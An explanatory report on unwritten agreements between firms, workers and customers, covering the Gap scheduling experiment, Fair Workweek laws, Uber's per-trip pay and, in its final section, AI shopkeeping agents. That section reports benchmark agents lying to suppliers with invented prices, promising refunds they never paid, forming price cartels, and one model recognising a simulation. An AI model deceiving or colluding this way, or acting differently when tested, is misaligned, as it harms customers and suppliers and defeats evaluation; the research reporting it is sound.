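The Shift Project surveys can't prove that the schedules cause the harm. Each worker answers only once, so the researchers can't compare the same person before and after a schedule gets worse. They adjust for pay, hours, age and time in the job, but a badly run store may have both last-minute changes and a bullying boss, and the boss may be causing the poor sleep. Only about 1% of the people who see the advertisements complete the survey. To check for bias, the researchers ran pairs of opposing advertisements. One pair, for example, targeted people who loved their jobs and people who hated them. The researchers found the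 same relationships in both groups. They also found that their results were close to those of standard government surveys.

More importantly, workers reported what their employer did to their schedules, but they may not know whether a program or a manager was responsible. The surveys therefore show how common these practices are in the kind of firm that uses scheduling software, but not how much of the instability the software causes.

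### The Gap experiment

Joan Williams, Susan Lambert and Saravanan Kesavan ran their experiment in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. They had first tried out their ideas in three of the stores, after which Gap ordered all its American stores to post schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts. The experiment tested the effect of going further. The researchers randomly assigned the other 25 stores either to make more changes or to follow only the two company-wide rules. The three trial stores joined the first group, so 19 stores made extra changes and nine did not.

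Managers in the 19 stores set standard start and end times and tried to give each worker the same shifts every week. They offered a core group a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours. Workers could swap shifts through a phone app, Shift Messenger, without asking a manager. In 13 stores that seemed short-handed at particular times, Gap also paid for extra staff, usually one or two people for four hours a day.

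Schedules became only a little steadier. The researchers measured instability by dividing the standard deviation of a worker's weekly hours by her average hours, which gave 0.71 for the typical worker. For someone who averages 15 hours a week, the standard deviation would be almost 11 hours. The changes reduced the ratio by 4% for a worker with average experience, which in this example would lower the standard deviation by less than half an hour. Most workers did not get more hours, although the core group did.

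The effect on the business was much larger. The 2018 report found that median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. The team's later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, put the increase in sales at 3.3% and found that the stores used 1.8% less labour, so productivity rose by 5.1%. These figures compare all the stores assigned to make the changes, including those whose managers did little to carry them out, with all the others. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* gives an estimate of 16.4% after allowing for how far each store complied, but that relies on more assumptions.

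More of the stores' visitors bought something, and they spent more, though the number of visitors did not rise. Managers said that workers with regular shifts knew where the stock was and which promotions ran on which days. These workers also arrived on time more often, partly because they could catch the same bus every day.

Overall turnover did not change, but more experienced staff stayed. The average worker who quit had been with Gap for 25.5 months, and the changes lowered that figure by 10.8 months. Managers seem to have given the steadiest schedules to their most experienced people. In a press report reposted by Low (2018), Kesavan called this "the rational thing" for managers to do. The researchers found no sign that newer staff ended up with less stable hours. Workers' sleep also improved by 6% to 8%, so the link that surveys found between schedules and sleep is probably not a coincidence.

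### Was it a mistaken breach?

If steadier schedules raised sales and saved labour, then Gap had been losing money on the unsteady ones, which would make them a mistaken breach. The scheduling software could lead to such a mistake because it counted the wages a store saved when it cut hours but left out the cost of untidy shelves, losing experienced staff, customers who couldn't find anyone to help them, and the time managers spent repairing the schedule.

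Suppose a store can save $52 by cancelling a four-hour shift at $13 an hour, but may upset the worker enough that they quit. Gap's managers said they usually got 8 to 12 hours of paid time to train a new hire, which would cost up to $156 at that wage. If the software counted only this cost, it would cancel the shift unless doing so raised the chance of quitting by more than about 33 percentage points. If replacing an experienced worker actually costs $1,500, cancelling is a mistake even if it raises that chance by only 3.5 percentage points.

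The forecast can also hide the error. A store that is short of staff loses sales, and those low sales become the basis for next year's staffing. The forecast will then be accurate, because a store with too few people will again sell too little. Head office can meet a quarterly target by cutting hours, and the damage appears later in the stores.

The case that the breach was a mistake is good but incomplete. The two company-wide rules, on notice and on-call shifts, applied in all 28 stores, so the experiment could not measure whether those promises paid for themselves. When the experiment ended, Gap cut the notice period from two weeks to ten days, which suggests that the company found the longer notice costly or awkward. The stores also made several changes at once, so the effect of steadier hours alone is unknown.

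The extra staff seem unlikely to explain the result, since they cost only about $31,200, compared with an estimated $2.9 million in additional revenue. Even if sales truly rose by 3.3% instead of 7%, and only a tenth of the additional revenue was profit, Gap would have earned several times what it spent. However, some of the revenue may have been diverted from other Gap stores, because a shopper who finds her size in one store doesn't need to visit another.

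The gains also came largely through experienced workers. A store loses much less when someone quits after two months, so breaking promises to new or easily replaced staff may still be profitable. A firm that used the Gap results only to increase profit might give stable hours to the workers it most wants to keep and continue changing everyone else's.

### Software, managers or head office?

The same experiment provides the strongest evidence that software was not the main cause of the instability. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in a store's weekly payroll hours, and Kesavan and Kuhnen found the same share at the department store. An algorithm that followed demand perfectly would therefore have given workers much steadier schedules than they got.

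Managers blamed head office for much of the remaining disruption. One expected 250 boxes of stock and received 11. Another had to change the shop window three times in a week as promotions changed. A visit by senior executives could require an extra 100 to 150 hours of work at four days' notice, and one store spent 70 hours preparing for a visit that never took place. Workers also caused some disruption when they called in sick or couldn't come in.

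Managers also have their own reasons to limit workers' hours. The *New York Times* article on Starbucks, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reported that employers often pay managers according to how efficiently they staff their stores. At Gap, a manager who exceeded the allotted hours could expect an email to the whole district with the store highlighted in red.

But the software made it harder for managers to keep promises. Gap's managers could not copy a good schedule from one week to the next, so they had to override the program to give someone the same shifts. Head office discouraged overrides, and some people there dismissed managers' complaints as "emotional scheduling", a phrase that software vendors had promoted. Like the leasing agents who used RealPage's software, managers had to do extra work to keep an informal agreement.

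Overriding the program also saved time. Managers in one large store had spent three days on each schedule, but it took them four hours once they built it around regular shifts.

Software can also enforce a promise. When Gap banned on-call shifts, it changed the program so that managers could no longer enter them, and the practice stopped at once. The two-week notice rule depended on managers and took longer to become routine. Three stores that kept losing their managers largely failed to follow it. Starbucks had the same kind of problem on a larger scale when it relied on thousands of store managers to keep its 2014 promises.

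The shift-swapping app protects workers in a different way. A manager who needs someone at short notice can post the shift for volunteers instead of putting workers on call. Workers can also give away shifts they don't want, but this helps less if they need the money, and the app can't create hours for those who want more. In weeks when they used the app, workers at the 19 stores worked an average of one hour less than originally scheduled.

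The software was probably not the main source of the instability at Gap, but it passed head office's late decisions and tight budgets on to workers, and it left out the costs that might have led head office to act differently.

### Laws on predictable schedules

Some American authorities have turned parts of the unwritten exchange into legal duties, in some cases by using existing law. In 2015 New York's attorney general alleged that on-call shifts broke a state rule on pay for people who report for work, and six national retailers dropped the shifts. The next year, nine attorneys general pressed 15 retailers to do the same, and all 15 ended on-call shifts or promised to.

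Ten places, including Seattle, Chicago and the state of Oregon, have passed scheduling laws, usually called Fair Workweek laws. They typically require large chains to give two weeks' notice of schedules, pay extra for late changes, and offer new hours to current staff before hiring anyone else. New York City's law for fast-food chains also bans scheduling a worker to close one night and open the next morning unless the worker agrees in writing and receives an extra $100.

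*Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) is the broadest evaluation. It uses Shift Project surveys of more than 87,000 workers at 217 companies between 2017 and 2023. For each of five laws, it compares how schedules changed for covered workers with how they changed for workers in places without such a law. This removes existing differences between the places, as long as schedules in both would otherwise have followed the same trend.

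| Outcome | Before the law | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | Up 13 points |
| Worked a clopening in the past month | 45% | Down 8 points |
| Late change to a shift in the past month | 65% | Down 6 to 7 points |
| Cancelled shift in the past month | 15% | No clear effect |
| On-call shift in the past month | 24% | No clear effect |
| Usual weekly hours | 33.6 | No clear effect |

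The effects on notice and clopenings held up in every version of the analysis, while the effect on late changes was less certain. The researchers had no figures for what the laws cost employers, but they found no sign that employers recovered the money through lower wages or fewer benefits.

The results varied widely by city. In New York City, the share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 25 percentage points and clopenings fell by 15 points. In Philadelphia, the share with two weeks' notice rose by only about 5 points. In Chicago, where the law took effect early in the pandemic, late changes and cancellations rose slightly. Schneider and colleagues suggest that New York did best because it enforced its law most strongly. The city had been investigating Starbucks since 2022, though the settlement came two years after the last survey and so can't itself explain the result.

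Earlier studies of single laws mostly agree. In Seattle, workers got more notice and fewer last-minute changes, with no effect on their hours. In Emeryville, California, researchers sent daily text messages to 78 working parents and found that their schedules had become more stable. Separate studies of Oregon and New York City found no overall effect on employment.

Oregon is the main exception on schedules. Researchers who interviewed 98 workers there concluded that the law had been broadly ineffective, partly because employers exploited unclear rules to avoid complying. The clearest evidence of harm comes from the economist Aaron Yelowitz, who studied four laws and found that more people worked part-time when they wanted full-time jobs. But he used a general government survey, from which he could not reliably identify the workers the laws covered. A study of three employers' scheduling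 records found no such increase in part-time work and no fall in hiring.

The laws seem to work best where a breach is easy to prove. Anyone can check when a store posted its schedule. It is harder to prove whether a worker wanted to go home early or agreed because her manager suggested it, and managers were often unsure which late changes required extra pay. Legislators have therefore had most success with advance notice, while protection against cancelled shifts still depends largely on whether the employer chooses to keep its word.

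From December 8, 2026, construction employers in New York State will generally owe workers money if they cancel a shift without enough notice, or if workers arrive and get fewer hours than they expected, according to Littler's *New York Enacts Construction Reporting Pay Act*.

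## What happened when software began to set pay job by job?

Ride-hailing and delivery companies used to pay by a known formula, but several now use software to compute a separate offer for each job. Many people who drive or deliver through an app no longer know what an hour of work pays. Records from hundreds of Uber drivers show that pay became harder to predict and suggest that it fell for many of them. The records give much weaker support to the more serious charge that the software works out how little each person will accept.

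### From a rate to an offer

When Uber launched in Britain, it based fares on distance and time and took a fixed commission, first 20% and later 25%. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that Uber began to calculate the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately in early 2023. Both now depend on the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

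In the United States, the link between fare and pay weakened earlier. Uber acknowledged in 2017 that a pricing system it had introduced the year before might leave drivers with a smaller share of some fares (Morris, 2017, *Uber's New Fare System Raises Its Cut While Angering Drivers*). But American drivers still earned a set rate per mile and per minute until Uber began replacing it with "upfront fares". The new system had reached 24 cities by early 2022, according to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022). Instacart, DoorDash and Shipt had made a similar change for their couriers a few years earlier. With the change, Uber's app also began showing drivers the pay and destination before they accepted a trip, which they had long asked for.

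Sam Vance, a driver in Columbus, Ohio, showed The Markup two of his trips. One passenger paid $30 for a 20.9-mile trip, and Vance got $14 while Uber got $13. Another paid $22 for an 8.8-mile trip, and Vance got $6 while Uber got $9. The rest went to taxes and airport fees. At his old average of about $1 a mile, Vance would have earned roughly $21 and $9. Uber said these trips were not necessarily representative, and that it had seen no effect on earnings in cities that had used the system for more than six months. It also said long trips would now pay less and short ones more.

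A change of that kind can raise the company's total share without changing its average share. Suppose a driver makes one short trip and one long one.

| Trip | Passenger pays | Driver's pay at 25% commission | Driver's pay under separate offers | Uber's new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | £10 | £7.50 | £9 | 10% |
| Long | £40 | £30 | £24 | 40% |
| Both | £50 | £37.50 | £33 | 34% |

Uber's share still averages 25% per trip, the average of 10% and 40%. But Uber now keeps £17 of the £50 instead of £12.50, because it takes the larger percentage from the larger fare. Uber could truthfully say that its average share hadn't changed, even though it was keeping more of the money.

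### What British drivers' records show

Something similar happened in Britain. Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips that 258 Uber drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had obtained their records from Uber with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The hourly figures below compare the year before the change with the year after it. They are adjusted for inflation, but do not deduct what drivers spent on fuel, insurance and repairs.

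| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |

Uber kept more than half of some fares and lost money on other trips by paying the driver more than the passenger had paid. Because it took a larger share of expensive fares, the money it kept for each hour a driver spent on a trip rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. An Uber spokesman said that the very high cuts reported in the press disappeared when averaged over a week, and that the company's share had been stable for years. Uber's mean share of fares did not change, which is consistent with his statement.

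Drivers' hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting time counts and by only 3% if it doesn't, so longer waits probably explain most of the fall. Uber doesn't pay drivers to wait, and the drivers blamed the company for recruiting too many newcomers, which it could also have done under a fixed commission. The researchers don't claim that the new pay system caused the decline, and people who sign up with an advocacy group may be more likely to have had trouble with Uber. But of the 114 drivers they could follow through both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

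The loss of predictability is easier to attribute to the new system. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as its length and the time of day. Trained on trips from 2021, the model explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. Trained on 2022, it predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average for every trip would have. Trained on 2023, it explained 89% of the variation in 2024. The new pay therefore followed a pattern, but drivers' experience of the old one no longer helped them decide when and where to work.

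### How much does Uber keep in the United States?

In *How Uber Became A Cash-Generating Machine*, Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, argues that upfront pricing made Uber more profitable at its drivers' expense (cited in Columbia Business School's *Uber's Algorithm and Driver Pay*, 2025). Using data from market-research firms, Sherman estimated that Uber's share of fares was 40% by the third quarter of 2023, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*. He also found that drivers' average monthly income fell by 17% that year, more than at rival companies. Monthly income depends on how many hours people drive, so hourly pay may not have fallen by the same amount.

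Sherman later analyzed nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, who had made about 50,000 trips. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that Uber's share exceeded half of the fare in some cities. Uber disputes the estimates and says its share averaged 21% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the news aggregator Feedbagel's *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*.

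The disagreement is partly about what to count. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), from NELP, a group that campaigns for workers, gives an example in which a passenger paid $48.55 after a discount and the driver got $15.96. Uber's share was 67% of what the passenger paid, or 72% of the undiscounted fare of $57.12, before subtracting any taxes or fees that Uber passes on to others.

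Uber's share is lower in larger samples. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 30% across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, and *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026) reports an average of 23% across 1.9 million trips by 647 drivers. Sherman's highest figures are therefore more likely to describe certain cities and drivers than Uber as a whole.

The rise began before per-trip offers. The car website Jalopnik examined 14,756 fares in 2019 and calculated that Uber was already keeping 35%, a figure Uber disputed, according to Mission Local's *As rideshare prices skyrocket, Uber and Lyft take a bigger bite* (2021). Sherman also dates the start of the widening gap to 2019, but found that it grew sharply after the 2022 switch.

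### Does pay depend on who the driver is?

The law professor Veena Dubal made the best-known case against these systems. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), which drew on fieldwork among ride-hailing drivers, she argued that companies use data about individual workers to pay them differently for the same work. In LPE Project's *The House Always Wins*, she writes that people with the same skill, working for the same company at the same time, may earn different hourly pay. She also objects that workers can hardly predict what they will earn, which makes work resemble gambling.

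Separate offers make such discrimination possible but don't prove it. WFDD (2023) reported that two brothers who drove for Uber opened their apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs at slightly different pay. They could only guess at the reason. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup in 2022 that an algorithm could learn the lowest rate a driver would take, but he had no evidence that Uber's did. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". That could mean lower offers for drivers who accept anything, or more airport trips for drivers who like them.

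Kala built a model of how a company could learn what a driver will accept. Suppose one driver would do a trip for $8 and another only for $12, and Uber can't tell them apart. It offers each of them $8. If neither thinks ahead, the first accepts and the second refuses, so next time Uber can offer $8 to the first and $12 to the second. A driver who foresees this has a reason to refuse some early offers they would otherwise accept, much as shoppers in Porat's experiment could refuse a price to get a lower one later. In the model, drivers who refuse such offers earn more on average.

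Kala then looked for this pattern in American trips from 2021 to 2025. Uber switched to upfront fares in 31 of the 46 states in the data, at two different times in 2022, and kept the old rates in the other 15. Kala compared how pay changed in the two groups of states, allowing for each trip's length, time and place. Pay fell by about $1 a trip in the states that switched. A driver whose rejection rate was 10 percentage points lower lost another 11 cents a trip, or about $14 a month for a typical driver.

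This is the most direct test so far, but it comes from a preliminary draft, and its estimates of the average loss range from $0.69 to $2.41 depending on the method. The link with rejection rates is also statistically weak, and it has another possible explanation. Under the old system, American drivers couldn't see a trip's pay before they accepted it. Suppose two similar trips now pay $9 and $13 for reasons that have nothing to do with the driver. A driver who accepts both will average $11 a trip, while one who rejects the lower offer will earn $13. Drivers who reject more offers would therefore start to earn more per trip than others after the switch, even if Uber made everyone the same offers. Kala's data don't include rejected offers, so they can't show which explanation is right.

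In the British records, by contrast, drivers who did as well or better after the change tended, if anything, to accept slightly more of the trips offered to them. The two findings are compatible because Binns and colleagues measured pay per hour and Kala measured pay per trip. A driver who accepts every trip may earn less on each one but spend less time waiting.

Counting waiting time also makes the American losses look smaller. Kala found that waits between trips shortened by about 1.6 minutes. Using the averages in the data, a loss of $1 a trip with that shorter wait lowers hourly earnings only from about $28.90 to $28.50. Passengers gained because fares fell by about $2.88 a trip. In Britain, by contrast, fares and waits both rose.

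Time, place and the trip itself seem to explain nearly all the differences in pay. Lasting differences between drivers account for only about 2% of the variation in Kala's data, and some of that reflects skill or local knowledge. The evidence that pay is unpredictable, as Dubal complains, is therefore much stronger than the evidence that companies discriminate between individuals. The companies have the records that could show whether offers depend on the driver. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the FTC's October 2026 orders cover pay at Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart.

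### Did Uber break a promise?

Ride-hailing drivers may never have had an implicit promise about pay. In America, most are independent contractors who choose when to log in and can leave at any time. Each trip is a new offer, and a driver who dislikes the pay can refuse it. One driver told Binns and colleagues that when he challenged Uber about its cut, the company answered that he had seen the price and accepted it. Fortune (2015) reported that Uber had already lowered its commission to attract drivers and raised it to earn more in established cities, so a cautious driver would not have counted on a permanent rate.

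Workers can have an implicit contract even if they are legally contractors, because it depends on whether they had good reason to expect certain treatment and relied on it. Many of them had long experience of the old terms. The average driver in Kala's data made about 130 trips a month and had first signed up more than six years earlier, though not everyone had driven continuously. The objection that drivers are contractors is even weaker in Britain, where the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage.

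The old commission also resembled a reference transaction, because Uber advertised it and drivers could check it against every fare. When Uber tested commissions of up to 30% in San Francisco and San Diego in 2015, it charged them only to new drivers. This matches the view in the Canadian surveys that current workers have a claim to their existing wage but their replacements do not. The later switch to separate offers changed the terms for existing drivers too.

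Drivers could reasonably expect Uber to keep the rule linking pay to fares, probably more than they could expect any particular percentage. Under a fixed commission, a higher fare meant higher pay, so drivers had little reason to object when Uber charged passengers more. Binns and colleagues call this a "mutually beneficial compact". It ended when Uber began making separate offers to passengers and drivers. Under dual entitlement, Uber could have justified lower pay by pointing to higher costs, and it did face some new costs in Britain after the court's decision. The Oxford study doesn't measure those costs, so it can't show how much of the extra £3.23 an hour was profit.

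Drivers who spent money because they relied on the old terms have the strongest complaint. Suppose someone wants £12 an hour for her time and expects to spend £3 an hour on fuel and £4 on buying a car. She will sign up only if the work pays at least £19. Once she has bought the car, if she can't resell it for a good price, she will keep driving for anything above £15, at least until she has to replace it. Software that learned from her choices would detect that threshold and could lower her pay to about £15, removing the £4 an hour she had counted on to cover the car. Trip records can't show how many drivers bought cars because of the old commission, though, and it is easier to recover money spent on a car than money spent on training that only one employer values.

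This arrangement is the reverse of Okun's career job, because the driver bears the cost of getting started and Uber loses little when a driver leaves. It loses almost no margin if another driver is already waiting nearby. The old commission was therefore a fragile implicit contract, even if drivers relied on it, and dropping it looks more like a profitable breach than a mistaken one. Dropping it would hurt Uber only if enough drivers left to make cars scarce. Drivers' longer waits for trips in Britain suggest that cars had not become scarce there by 2024.

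### Pay software in other workplaces

There is little evidence from outside ride-hailing. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) says that ordinary employers rarely use a separate program to set wages. More often, they build rules into their scheduling, timekeeping and payroll software, which may deduct break time automatically or decide who qualifies for a bonus. These rules can cost workers money without their noticing, but applying one rule to everyone is different from searching for the lowest wage each person will accept.

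In 2020, IBM's union in Japan complained that the company wouldn't explain how it used AI to help evaluate staff and decide on raises. IBM later agreed in a settlement to disclose the 40 categories of data involved, according to Fordham Law News. The case shows that IBM used software to help decide on raises, but not that it used the software to identify employees who would stay without one.

Apps that fill single nursing shifts could easily price each shift as Uber prices a trip, and a nurse's record of accepted shifts would reveal much the same thing as a driver's record of accepted trips. But there seems to be no study of nurses' pay records comparable to those of drivers'. Dubal predicts that the practice will spread because other employers also want to control labour and keep wages flexible.

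### Laws on personalized pay

American law generally allows a company to pay people different amounts for the same job, as long as it respects the minimum wage and doesn't discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. Making Uber drivers employees would not change that. In Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, Dubal points out that employees would gain a wage floor, overtime and the right to form a union, but Uber could still personalize pay above the floor.

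Colorado came close to banning employers from using data on workers' behaviour or personal characteristics to set individual wages. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* (2026) covered contractors as well as employees and defined wages to include the assignment of tasks that affect earnings. According to the legislature's summary, *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), employers could still have varied pay by seniority or task if they disclosed what data they used. The House passed the final version by 41 votes to 23 and the Senate by 19 to 15.

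Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill in June 2026. It would also have restricted personalized prices, and most of his reported objections were to that part. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Governor Polis* (2026) reported that he thought the bill would discourage discounts. The wage rules therefore failed largely because of his objections to the price rules.

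According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), California enacted four laws on AI at work in September 2026, covering dismissal and discipline, notice of layoffs, and surveillance. As Xinhua describes them, none limits how software sets pay.

Colorado's bill might have changed less than its supporters hoped, even if it had become law. A company could still have set pay for each trip by its length, time and place, which seem to explain most of the variation in drivers' pay. A second Colorado bill would have tied every driver's pay to fares again by limiting a ride-hailing company's share to 20% of the fare. A committee shelved it, according to the legislature's *Labor and Employment Summary of Major Legislation* (2026).

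## What do AI agents do with unwritten agreements?

Most pricing software works only on numbers, so an unwritten promise affects its choices only if someone turns it into a number or a limit. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from enormous amounts of text, including customers' complaints about price gouging and economists' papers on fairness. Companies can now run such a model as an agent, which writes emails, orders stock and sets prices without a person approving each step. An agent that has learned what customers expect might keep promises that nobody programmed into it.

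### Do models know the norms?

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, put the snow shovel question to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and later to GPT-4. They told the model to answer as one of six political characters, from a socialist to a libertarian, and varied the new price of the $15 shovel from $16 to $100. Left-leaning characters always called the original increase to $20 unfair or very unfair, as 82% of the Canadians had. Conservative and libertarian characters were more tolerant.

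The original survey was probably in GPT-4's training data, so Horton and colleagues checked whether the model was repeating a memorized answer. They translated the question into ten languages and replaced the shovel with other goods, such as bread on the morning before a holiday. They also asked GPT-4 to write versions that would change the answers. The reworded questions gave much the same results, and the results from the translations differed only slightly.

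GPT-4's answers differed from people's in other ways. It rated large increases as less fair than small ones, whereas the Canadians had rated 5% and 15% increases almost the same. For about half of the combinations of price and character, it gave the same answer all 100 times, which no group of people would do. For a shop, it matters more that GPT-4's verdict depended on the character in the prompt. It could apply either the norm against gouging or the case for market prices, so knowing that an agent understands the norms isn't enough to predict which one it will follow.

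Tests of newer models have mostly used divisions of money or goods instead of prices. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that models, like people, approve of fewer divisions when asked whether a division is "fair" instead of "acceptable". Models with advanced reasoning were less sensitive to the wording. A firm that asks an AI system whether a price increase is acceptable may therefore get a more lenient answer than one that asks whether it is fair.

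In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and AI models could pay to punish an uneven split. People punished more as the split got worse and less as punishment got more expensive. The models punished far more often than people did, even for a split of 16 to 14. They punished hardly more often when the split was 20 to 10. The cost of punishing also had less effect on the models, which had no money of their own to lose.

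Some models may apply fairness norms when nobody wants them to. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell various consumer goods. Their answers were low, and the paper suggests this may be partly because models tend to name a "fair price". A real shop had a similar problem the year before.

### An office shop run by Claude

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic instructed the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, and employees could message it on Slack.

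Claudius rarely took advantage of anyone, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when a citrus fruit went from $2.50 to $2.95. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. But employees talked it into giving out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave away a tungsten cube, sold other metal cubes below cost, and lost money overall.

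Claudius seems to have been giving in to pressure more than keeping a promise. Dual entitlement entitles customers to the usual terms, not to a price below cost. If anyone who argues gets a discount, customers who don't argue pay more. Customers also couldn't rely on Claudius's terms. After an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when almost all its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would stop using discount codes, but it started offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree.

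In December 2025 Anthropic published a second report, *Project Vend* (2025), on a later phase of the experiment. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools made the shop profitable, although people could still manipulate it. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked another shopkeeping agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). After losses like these, an owner will probably tell the next agent to give more weight to profit.

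### Told to maximize the balance

A simulation by Andon Labs, the safety-testing company that helped Anthropic run the shop, shows what can happen then. The first version mainly tested whether agents could stay organized. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that the better models usually made a profit from a simulated vending machine, but that every model had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or failed in other ways. Agents have since become much better at making money, and some do it dishonestly.

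Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It pays $2 a day for its location, finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. The agent is told that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average balance of $8,018. According to Claude World, a third-party website, the model's instructions included the words "Do whatever it takes". When a simulated customer named Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, the agent politely promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it. Its written reasoning included the phrase "Every dollar counts". *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* adds that the model tried to coordinate prices with competitors and deceived suppliers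 about its past purchases.

Bonnie's $3.50 refund was less than 0.05% of the final balance, but a real shop might have lost more than $3.50 by withholding it. Suppose a regular customer brings in $1 of margin a week. With the weekly weight of 0.99 used earlier, her future purchases are worth $99 to the shop, so withholding the refund loses money on average if it raises the chance of losing her by more than about 3.5 percentage points.

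The simulation gives the agent little reason to make that calculation. Andon Labs names four influences on sales: the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price. If an unpaid refund has no effect on later sales, the chance of losing a customer is zero and every refund is a pure loss. The deadline further weakens the case for paying refunds, because nothing after the year's end counts. With four weeks left, even a customer who would remember an unpaid refund would be worth only $3.90, and the agent would make more by keeping the refund unless she was about 90% certain to leave.

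Vending-Bench can show that a model will break a promise when its instructions reward it for doing so, but the model may simply be responding to the test's incentives. The benchmark can't show how often the same model would break promises in a shop that depends on repeat customers.

In September 2026 Andon Labs tested three newer models on Vending-Bench in six solo runs each, and also had them compete at the same location in a version called the Arena. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The table includes two slightly older models for comparison.

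| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not been charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

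Some of the lies were elaborate. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the lower figures were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, one supplier refused it a discount, and it told a second supplier that the first was charging the discounted price. The second supplier matched it. Opus 5 treated customers no better, paying them a total of $8.54 across six Arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

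Most of this misconduct involved explicit statements, such as an invented quote or a promised refund. It is not direct evidence of whether the agents would honour an unstated understanding, such as not charging more for a cold drink on a hot day. By inference, an agent that breaks a promise it has just written seems unlikely to be more careful with an unspoken one.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. If it treated the exercise as a game, it might treat a real person in Bonnie's position better. But a model that thinks someone is checking its honesty could behave better in a test than in a real shop.

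Experiments with real customers avoid both problems, but they are still tiny. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and compete to make the most profit. By early December 2026, eight of the businesses had made 11 sales between them, and all eight had lost money. That is too few sales to show much about how many customers come back.

### The model or the instruction?

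All the models in the table had the same goal, and the most profitable one never lied, so the goal doesn't make deception inevitable. A model that never lies could still openly refuse every refund, though. Training clearly matters too, but successive models have not become steadily more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 had largely stopped the deception seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although it still joined some price cartels and made less money. The deceptive bargaining returned in Fable 5, Anthropic's next model in the tests, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

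A shop that replaces one model with another could thus change how it treats people without changing its instructions, much as a corporate raider can break unwritten promises that previous managers made.

To find the effect of the instruction, researchers have to change it while keeping the model the same. Horton and colleagues did this with a simple game in which one player chooses between two divisions of money. Without further guidance, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and a DeepSeek model tended to choose the division with the larger total. Adding one sentence of instruction was enough to change this. When told to care only about their own payoff, the models took the most for themselves. When told to care only about fairness, they almost always chose the more equal division.

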